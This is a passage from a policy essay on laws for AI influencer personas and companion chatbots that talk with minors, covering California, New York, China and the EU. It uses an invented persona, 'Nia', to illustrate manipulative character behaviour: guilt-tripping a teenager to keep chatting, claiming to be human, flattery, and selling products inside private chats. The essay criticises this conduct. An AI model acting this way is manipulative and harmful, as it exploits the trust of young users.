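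| India's advertising code | Yes | Yes, in adverts | Partly | Industry code since 2021 |
| UK advertising code | Yes | No | No | Industry code |

The rules differ most on the gym picture. China requires a visible label on it and the EU may require one, but the American, Indian and British rules do not. Followers can grow attached to a persona through its unpaid posts alone. A follower in New York could look at Nia every day for six months and not see a synthetic label until the account starts selling. Followers who find out late that a persona is synthetic can feel betrayed, which gives operators a reason to label unpaid posts too.

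### Where the rules mention minors

The American synthetic performer laws have no special rules for young viewers. Hawaii's Act 247 mentions minors once, in a passage about federal law on explicit content. SAG-AFTRA, the American actors' union, backed New York's law partly to protect performers from being replaced, and Governor Kathy Hochul, who signed it, also spoke of respecting the creative workforce. This helps explain why the label depends on whether an advert contains a synthetic performer, not on who is watching.

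The older advertising rules put more emphasis on age. The FTC warns in its Guides that practices acceptable in adverts for adults may be questionable in adverts for children. Under the EU directive, when a practice targets a group that is vulnerable because of age or for another reason, authorities judge it from the viewpoint of an average member of that group. The British and Indian rules also have provisions on advertising to children.

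Under the EU's AI Act, the duty to reveal an AI system depends on whether the AI would be obvious to a well-informed and observant person, which seems to describe an adult. A recital, a non-binding explanatory passage, adds that providers should take age into account when a system is meant for young people. This could matter a lot for Nia. An agency might say that its fitness account is for everyone, but that defence looks weak if its own statistics show that most followers are fifteen. Hawaii passed a separate law on AI companions and minors, the Hawaii Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Disclosure and Safety Act* (2026), on the same day as Act 247.

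### Industry objections and the replies

The main complaint from business is that the American laws require labels on adverts that deceive nobody. TechNet's *Floor Alert* (2026), sent to California legislators on behalf of several trade groups, objected that SB 1050 covers synthetic performers who illustrate a theme and make no claim about the product. TechNet argued that these labels make the important ones less effective. It wanted labels to be required only where an advert would probably mislead a reasonable consumer about something material.

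*California's Senate Bill 1050 takes a narrower approach*, an analysis by the libertarian Reason Foundation, compares synthetic performers with actors. California does not require advertisers to disclose that people in an advert are actors. Advertisers add "actor portrayal" when a scene looks like real customers describing their own experience, and the foundation would limit labels for synthetic performers in the same way. Robert Freund, an advertising lawyer quoted by Net Influencer, also says it is not obvious that anyone is harmed just because a figure looks real and isn't.

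According to the law firm MSK, the stated justification for New York's bill is that people become less able to tell fact from fiction when they receive no notice. Rothaus adds that the danger is greatest when a whole influencer account is fictional and its followers don't know.

The comparison with actors suits a bank advert in which a generated clerk smiles behind a counter, but it works less well for Nia. An actor who advertises protein powder has a real human body, while the agency chose how Nia's arms look, and in a fitness advert the arms serve as evidence for the product. TechNet's proposed test might cover this advert, since a court could treat the body as a claim about the product. But a teenager can still compare herself with Nia when the picture has no caption. Since labels did not stop young adults from making that comparison, supporters of a broad label have a better case on honesty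 than on protecting viewers' self-esteem.

TechNet also asked California to exempt audio adverts, as New York does, arguing that a spoken notice uses up airtime and that the concern is weakest in audio. Rothaus disagrees with New York's exemption because "voice-over performers are performers too". Their arguments partly concern different people. An actor loses the same work whether a machine replaces a face or a voice, but a listener learns little from being told that an unfamiliar narrator reading out a price is synthetic. California kept audio in the law. For teenagers, the stronger reason to include it is that a voice they already know, such as Nia's, may recommend something on a podcast.

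The trade groups were most worried about lawsuits. They predicted that private plaintiffs would sue over whether a label was conspicuous enough, which would hurt small advertisers and local broadcasters most. They asked that only the attorney general enforce the law and that advertisers get 30 days to correct a mistake. California still allowed private lawsuits. Plaintiffs must show that they lost money, which limits speculative suits, and advertisers can avoid the dispute by using a large label in plain words. A correction period would help a shop that misread the rule, but it would also help an operator who never intended to comply. Many social media campaigns finish within a month, so the operator could wait to label each advert until somebody complained.

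Cooley expects New York's law to be challenged under the First Amendment, which protects Americans from being made to speak as well as from being silenced. It also sees possible opposition from the federal government, because President Trump signed an order against burdensome AI regulation on the day New York's law was signed. American courts are fairly tolerant of rules that require businesses to disclose plain facts to prevent deception. A label saying that a person is generated states a plain fact, but the link to deception is weak because New York's duty applies even to adverts that mislead nobody. TechNet and Reason Foundation also focus their criticism on this point. A label requirement limited to realistic figures in prominent roles, as in California, would be easier to defend.

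Advertisers also complain that the states' rules do not match. Jablon and Malouf warn that a company that complies in one state may not comply in another, and recommend keeping a searchable inventory of generated material. That is a real burden for a firm with thousands of adverts. The operator of a persona like Nia can solve the problem easily by putting the same clear notice on every post and at the start of every chat.

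## Design limits on AI characters that talk with minors

Telling a teenager that a machine writes a character's replies doesn't change the replies. Suppose the fifteen-year-old who asked Nia, the invented fitness influencer, how to get arms like hers keeps writing every evening. The agency's software records that she has fallen out with her best friend, and the character asks about it the next day. When she says good night, it replies that it had hoped she would stay a little longer. Even if the agency put "I am an AI" above every message and she believed it, that last reply would still make her feel guilty about going to bed.

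Lawmakers have started to regulate this kind of behaviour directly. China's rules took effect in July 2026. California and New York already require notices and break reminders, and both have passed stricter laws that take effect in 2027.

### The design choices in dispute

An operator decides whether its character will play a boyfriend or girlfriend, whether the character may claim to be human, and how it responds when a user wants to leave. The operator also decides how much the character remembers, whether it messages users when they aren't chatting, and whether it recommends products during conversations. Operators also choose how to check ages, what to do when a user mentions suicide, and how much warning to give before permanently shutting down a character.

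The table matches each choice to the newest rules for minors.

| Design choice | China, since July 2026 | New York, from January 2027 | California, mostly from July 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Romantic role-play | Ban, which also covers virtual relatives | Ban on any simulated personal relationship | Reasonable measures to prevent it |
| Guilt at leaving | Service must stop when the user asks | Ban on emotional appeals | Reasonable measures against discouraging breaks |
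| Claims to be human | Provider must say that it is AI | Ban, even for a fictional character | Reasonable measures to prevent them, plus regular notices |
| Memory | Users can delete chat histories | Nothing personal from an earlier session or from more than 12 hours ago | Off unless a parent turns it on, with an exception from age 16 |
| Notifications | No specific rule | Ban on unprompted questions about feelings | Push notifications off unless a parent turns them on |
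| Advertising in chat | Parents can cap spending | No specific rule | Clear label, no targeting by personal information |
| Age checks | Provider must identify minors | Operator must check before offering a restricted feature | Age signal from the device, or child protections for everyone |
| Crisis response | Contact with a guardian or emergency contact | Protocol under an earlier law | Referral to a crisis service, plus a parent alert or a direct helpline link |
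| Closing a character | Advance notice | No rule | No rule |

A duty to take "reasonable measures" is weaker than a ban. If a character flirts with a teenager once despite good safeguards, its operator may still have complied in California, but in New York that one message could be a violation.

### China's measures on human-like interaction

The Cyberspace Administration of China and four other government bodies wrote the measures, which cover AI services that imitate people to provide "sustained emotional interaction", according to *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026), a report by the state news agency Xinhua. The measures exclude customer service, work assistants and education. They would cover a nightly conversation about a lost friendship, but probably not a single automated answer about arm exercises.

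Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) reports that providers may not offer any minor a virtual partner or virtual family member, so a fifteen-year-old could not chat with a simulation of a dead grandmother. Children under 14 need a guardian's consent for any other human-like service. Providers must identify minors and put them in a separate "minor mode" with time limits and reminders that the character isn't real. Parents can read summaries of their child's use and block particular characters.

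Other duties protect users of every age. Providers must tell users that they are talking to AI, repeat this in a pop-up if someone shows signs of dependence, and display a reminder after every two hours of continuous use. Users must be able to leave easily, such as by pressing a button or typing a keyword, and providers may not prolong the conversation to stop them. The largest fine is 200,000 yuan (about $30,000), which is trivial for a big technology company, but the authorities can also order a service to close.

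Worry about young users was one motive for the limits. In a 2025 survey of over 8,500 Chinese minors, the China Youth and Children Research Center found that more than a fifth wanted to talk only to AI. Xinhua's report doesn't give the children's ages or the wording of the question, so they may have meant all the time or only when they were upset.

Several companies responded by removing characters for everyone. ByteDance's Doubao and Alibaba's Qwen, two of China's biggest AI apps, had let users build companions with fixed personalities. According to *China's AI companion rules force Doubao, Qwen shutdowns* (2026), Doubao announced on 3 July that the feature would close on 15 July and that users could not recover their data after 15 October. Qwen gave six days' notice for characters that users had made. Tencent had already removed a similar feature in June.

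Li Linlin, 24, had exchanged about 700,000 words with an AI boyfriend over two years and cried for days after losing access to it, according to ABC News' *Chinese users of AI companions bereft after government tightens regulations* (2026). The ban on virtual partners covers only minors, so the law did not require the companies to end her access. Closing the feature was probably cheaper than checking every user's age and building a minor mode. ByteDance now directs its former users to another of its apps, which offers AI characters and stories.

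### California's two laws

California's SB 243, in effect since January 2026, requires the operator of a companion chatbot to disclose that the chatbot is not human if a reasonable person could think otherwise. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must always disclose this and, at least every three hours during a continuing chat, remind the user to take a break, according to the text in LegiScan's *CA SB243*. The operator also needs a protocol for conversations about suicide and self-harm. It must report to the state each year how many crisis referrals it made, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*.

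The three-hour reminder probably reaches few teenagers. A girl who chats with a character for 40 minutes every evening spends about 243 hours a year with it and never triggers the reminder. Operators also have to remind only users they know are minors, so a company that never asks about age has few users to remind. Late amendments weakened the bill by replacing outside audits with self-reporting and exempting smart speakers and video games, and it lost some supporters, according to an analysis from the California Legislature.

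Governor Gavin Newsom signed a much stronger law, SB 1119, on 10 September 2026. Its other name, Adam's Law, commemorates Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who died by suicide in 2025 and whose parents blame ChatGPT. GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) reproduces the text. For every user under 18, the operator must start with four settings that only a parent can change:

- The character does not use earlier conversations in later ones.
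- It sends no push notifications.
- A continuous session lasts at most one hour.
- The user can spend at most two hours a day with all the operator's companion chatbots together.

If no parent has linked an account, the settings stay as they are. For 16- and 17-year-olds, the law appears to let an operator leave memory on if it has controls that stop the character from returning to risky topics. Nia's fifteen-year-old follower would fall under the stricter rule, so the character could not ask the next day about her best friend.

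The law also lists fourteen kinds of output that an operator must take reasonable measures to prevent. They include expressing romantic interest, claiming to be human or capable of emotion, claiming a special understanding of the child, discouraging breaks, and presenting a purchase as necessary to keep the relationship going. "I was hoping you'd stay" would probably count as discouraging a break. Operators must periodically repeat the automation notice during long conversations, in language that suits a child, but the law sets no interval.

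Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, reports that an operator must alert parents if it finds a credible and imminent threat of suicide or self-harm. The law's text requires the operator either to alert a parent, if the accounts are linked and the alert would not endanger the child, or to connect the child directly to a crisis helpline. This choice matters for a teenager who is afraid of a parent.

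The advertising rules have a gap that a persona's operator could exploit. Operators must label adverts and may not target them using a child's personal information, but they may use an interest in a product that the child expresses during the session. The duty to prevent unlawful adverts in conversation doesn't cover recommendations that a user explicitly requests. If Nia's follower asks which powder to buy, the agency could argue that naming the sponsor's brand only answers the question. The general duty to label advertising and the FTC's Endorsement Guides would still give regulators a strong case against the agency.

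Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one. For an operator with 10,000 teenage users in California, one negligent violation that affected all of them could cost up to $50 million. Families can sue over actual harm, but emotional harm has to amount to serious distress. Independent audits begin by 2029, and companies with revenue under $500 million are exempt until 2032. Until then, a small agency that runs one persona would have to follow the design rules but would not need an outside audit.

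SB 1119 also seems to leave a six-month gap in California's specific duties toward known minors. It deletes those duties from SB 243 without setting a later date for the deletion, so they should end on 1 January 2027, but their replacements start on 1 July. Unless another act fills the gap, California will have no special reminder for minors during that time, although the general notice and the self-harm protocol will remain.

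### New York's two laws

New York's first AI companion law took effect in November 2025 and protects users of every age. At the start of a conversation and at least every three hours while it continues, operators must tell users that the companion is not human. They must also have a protocol for users who express thoughts of suicide or self-harm.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed a second law on 28 October 2026, leaving the first in place. *An Act to amend the general business law* (New York State Senate, 2026) applies to any generative AI with a language interface that gives ongoing, adaptive responses, including ordinary assistants such as ChatGPT as well as companion apps. It exempts customer service, research and technical tools only if they cannot respond on other topics.

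The law prohibits twelve kinds of "unsafe" feature for minors. A character may not suggest that it is human, alive or feeling emotion, even if it presents itself as fictional. It may not imply a personal relationship, offer opinions as its own, flatter the user, or ask unprompted about feelings. Nia's automated reply, that Nia is proud of the fifteen-year-old, would probably break several of these rules. An AI-operated virtual influencer probably could not legally chat in character with a New York teenager, because its character depends on a first-person life story.

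An operator may offer the restricted features only to users it has verified as adults, so it can't avoid the restrictions by not asking users' ages. It must offer more than one verification method, including at least one that doesn't require government identification or that keeps the user anonymous to the operator. It may rely on a user's own statement of age only if the user claims to be a minor. The attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation, but the law doesn't create a right for families to sue.

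Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told LaCasse, in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*, that the categories are broadly worded and that it is unclear where ordinary responsiveness ends and prohibited behaviour begins. New York's text prohibits "flattery or sycophancy" without defining either word, so it may be unclear whether it covers normal praise, such as telling a child who has solved a sum, "Well done, that was a hard one." California prohibits only excessive praise.

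### Unfinished rules in Washington and Brussels

By July 2026, twelve American states had passed some form of chatbot safety law, according to LaCasse. In April, Senators Ted Cruz and Brian Schatz introduced the CHATBOT Act, which would let parents set time limits and switch off notifications. Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026) describes the SAFE KIDS Act, a broader framework that John Curtis and Adam Schiff proposed in June. In July, News 12's *Sens. Kim, Husted introduce bipartisan bill to regulate AI companion chatbots* (2026) reported a third bipartisan proposal, which would prohibit chatbots from having romantic interactions with children.

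The House and Senate disagree about how strict the rules should be. The House passed a package of online child safety measures on 29 June, but PYMNTS's *House Passes Bipartisan Children’s Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects* (2026) reported that differences with the Senate left the package's future unclear. In early August a Senate committee advanced four proposals covering addictive design and chatbots. Several senators had called the House package "toothless", according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*.

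The FTC opened an inquiry in September 2025 into several AI companies and the risks to children who use chatbots as companions, The Answer Detroit's *California governor signs law to protect kids* reported the next month. The agency used its power to demand information for a study, which can lead to a report or later cases but doesn't penalise anyone.

The EU's Digital Fairness Act is not yet law. The European Commission's work programme scheduled the proposal for the last quarter of 2026, and the Parliament and the member states must then agree on a text, which usually takes more than a year. For now, the AI Act requires providers to tell users they are dealing with an AI, and it bans systems that exploit a person's age to distort their behaviour in ways likely to cause significant harm. That ban could cover an extreme companion app, but regulators would first have to show the harm.

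### What companies changed first

In October 2025, the companion platform Character.AI announced that it would end under-18s' access to open-ended chat, in which the user can raise any subject and the character answers freely. It imposed a daily limit of two hours, lowered it over several weeks, and closed the chats on 25 November. Minors could still use the characters to make stories and videos. The company was facing questions from regulators and lawsuits from families, including one from a Florida mother whose teenage son had died by suicide. Character.AI and Google settled several lawsuits in early 2026, according to the New York State Senate's *AI Chatbot Ban for Minors Passes Internet & Technology Committee*.

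In autumn 2025, after criticism of how its chatbots talked with minors, Meta blocked the chatbots from discussing self-harm, disordered eating and romance with teenagers. In January 2026 it said it would pause teenagers' access to AI characters until it had built a version with parental controls. Teenagers kept access to Meta's general assistant. Meta called the pause temporary, but in August it stopped people of any age from making new characters.

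These decisions show that a large company can remove a risky feature within weeks. Because the decisions are voluntary, a company could reverse its own after the lawsuits end, and smaller competitors may not follow. Character.AI set no end date for its restriction, while Meta said from the start that it planned to bring the characters back.

### Keeping minors out

No operator can list in advance everything a language model might say to a minor. Excluding minors avoids that problem, and a regulator can check compliance by opening an account as a fourteen-year-old. Minors may also lose little, because the best evidence of benefit comes from characters that teach young children, and a ban on companions could exempt those. The GUARD Act, a Senate bill from October 2025, would ban AI companions for all minors. California has taken a narrower step, a four-year moratorium on chatbot toys for children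 under 16, according to the local news site DanvilleSanRamon.

To keep minors out, an operator has to check every user's age, including that of adults who would rather not show a passport to an app they confide in. New York's deletion rule reduces the privacy risk, but users still have to trust the company that runs the check.

American courts may also object to such limits. The Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling violent video games to minors in 2011, but in 2025 it upheld a Texas law requiring age checks on pornography sites. A companion app falls somewhere between those products, since it may help one teenager rehearse an apology and flirt with another. Newsom vetoed AB 1064, a near-ban on such apps for minors, in 2025. In his veto message, quoted in a California Legislature analysis, he argued that the state could not prepare young people for a world full of AI by keeping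 them from using it.

Teenagers can easily get around exclusion by borrowing an adult's account or taking the same troubles to a general assistant that has no character. Exclusion also cuts off those who are already attached to a character. Character.AI's gradual reduction was kinder than an overnight closure, but lonely users still lose the character in the end.

### Safe design by default

Supporters of design rules want companies to remove the harmful behaviour and leave the rest. They object to features such as remembering a child's secrets and pleading with the child to stay, neither of which a chatbot needs to help with French verbs. Default settings also protect children whose parents never open the settings menu. The idea has broad political support. California's Senate passed SB 1119 by 39 votes to 0 and the Assembly by 64 to 4, according to the California State Senate's *A Victory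 for Children*. OpenAI also backed the bill. On New York's law, Common Sense Media's *Prohibition on Unsafe Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026) argues that companies should answer for features that simulate companionship.

It is hard to write rules that restrict characters that plead with children without also restricting French tutors. The Business Council of New York State objected in *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* that an earlier version of the bill covered homework tools, language-learning apps and accessibility software. The later text has exemptions, but a tutor that can also discuss a pupil's hobbies might not qualify. A generative version of Elinor, the public television character that got young children talking about science, would break the rules if it told a New York five-year-old that it was excited to see a frog. CCIA (2026), a technology trade association, warned that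 vague terms would discourage companies from offering useful AI to young people, and wanted the law to cover only children under 13.

McQue (2026) reports in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* that companies are trying to shape state rules to exempt some of their key products. An exemption for general assistants would be especially generous because so many minors take personal problems to them.

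Design rules can also make a character less safe. Suppose a boy tells a chatbot on Monday that he has thought about hurting himself, and on Tuesday writes that he is tired of everything. California exempts information needed for a child's safety from its memory limit, so the operator could use Monday's message to interpret Tuesday's. The text of New York's rule has no such exemption and prohibits using anything about a minor's mental health from an earlier session, so the operator could not use Monday's message to recognize that Tuesday's is alarming. New York's attorney general can issue regulations and could clarify this before a case arises.

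Teenagers have less reason to lie about their age under design limits than under a ban, because they still have a usable chatbot. But California's daily limit applies separately to each operator, so a determined user could spend two hours with each of three companies' chatbots.

New York regulates what a chatbot may express, including opinions, which raises a free speech question because courts treat rules about content with suspicion. Whether a chatbot's output counts as protected speech is unsettled. In the Florida mother's lawsuit against Character.AI, a federal judge declined in May 2025 to hold that it did, at least at that stage. The case later settled, so an appeals court will not resolve the question there.

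### Parental control and education

Ambrose (2026) argues for leaving most decisions to families in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, published by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank with funding from technology companies. Ambrose's reasoning is that families differ, and that parents can judge a particular twelve-year-old better than a legislature can. Ambrose proposes that Congress require operating systems to offer a "child flag", which a parent switches on once when setting up a device. Apps with age-restricted content would have to check for the flag and block the child, and nobody else would need to prove their age.

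Ambrose also supports digital literacy, disclosure of paid content, and rules for conversations in which a child mentions suicide. The report opposes age checks for everyone, bans for minors, time limits, and reliance on warning labels.

The flag is the best of these ideas for privacy because it requires one fact from one parent. California's system is fairly similar, since it uses an age bracket that the device passes to the app. The main difference is that Ambrose's flag is optional, so the app would treat an unflagged child as an adult, while California requires operators to apply child protections when they cannot establish a user's age. Parental monitoring also reduces privacy, and a teenager who knows that a parent reads summaries may stop asking about sexuality or violence at home.

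This approach restricts speech the least and removes no useful characters, but it depends heavily on parents. Parents in the focus groups run by Mouritzen and colleagues felt unprepared to guide their children, and lessons about influencers lose their effect over time, at least among young adults. A child can also use an old tablet that nobody flagged. Children with the most attentive parents would get the most protection, although they probably need it less than other children do.

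### Liability after harm

Lawmakers are bad at predicting which feature will cause trouble, and companies know their own products best. A liability system lets a company design what it likes but makes it pay if a child gets hurt, which gives it a reason to fix dangers that no statute mentions. There is some evidence that this works, since Character.AI and Meta both restricted their characters while facing lawsuits. In October 2026 eight states sued OpenAI under consumer protection law, alleging that its chatbot had hurt children and deceived adults, according to ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026).

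A lawsuit comes only after the harm, which at worst is a child's death, and the family must show that the chatbot caused it. Even researchers who study attachment and well-being struggle to establish causes, and a court has only one child's history. This is one reason California also requires operators to keep conversations that indicate serious self-harm for at least three years. Those records can help a family prove its case, but they also mean that a company must store some of the most private things a teenager has written.

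Liability avoids one large intrusion because courts don't need to check every user's age. It does little about an anonymous operator abroad with no assets. Respectable companies, which have assets to lose, may withdraw a harmless character rather than defend it before a jury.

### Rules for personas that also chat

The companion laws are written for apps that people open to talk to a character. Nia's follower opened Instagram for the pictures and ended up in a private conversation with an account that makes money from advertising. None of the three sets of rules directly addresses that combination, and three additions would help.

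An AI character's account should name its operator. Followers who know that a character is virtual still can't tell who stores their messages or who their parents should complain to. The profile and the top of the chat could give a company name and a working contact address. A hobbyist, such as a nineteen-year-old who runs a cartoon cat, shouldn't have to publish a home address, so the platform could hold hobbyists' details privately and require public names only from accounts that earn money.

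An AI-operated persona should never claim to be human. New York's version of this rule also covers fiction, so it would rule out even a talking rabbit that says it is hungry. A narrower rule could allow a story but require the persona to disclose that it is AI when a user sincerely asks whether anyone is there or confides something serious. A model will sometimes misjudge which questions are sincere. An operator can reduce the damage by making the character step out of its role whenever a user asks if it is real, even if that spoils a few jokes. The persona also shouldn't claim to miss the user, since a child can take that literally even after learning that it is AI.

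The operator should not sell anything inside a personal conversation with a minor. California's labels and targeting limits help, but a character that has just comforted a fifteen-year-old still takes advantage of her trust when it recommends a product, even with a label. The simplest rule would cover every one-to-one chat with a minor, so that nobody has to decide which chats are personal. Nia could still advertise powder in public posts, where parents, researchers and regulators can see it. The rule would also apply to the tool that lets real Instagram creators have an AI answer their private messages and share links to favourite brands.

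If a follower asks which running shoes to buy, the character could describe what to look for in a shoe without naming a sponsor. Operators would reply that adverts pay for free chat, but an agency that can't afford to run the chat without selling to teenagers can limit it to adults.
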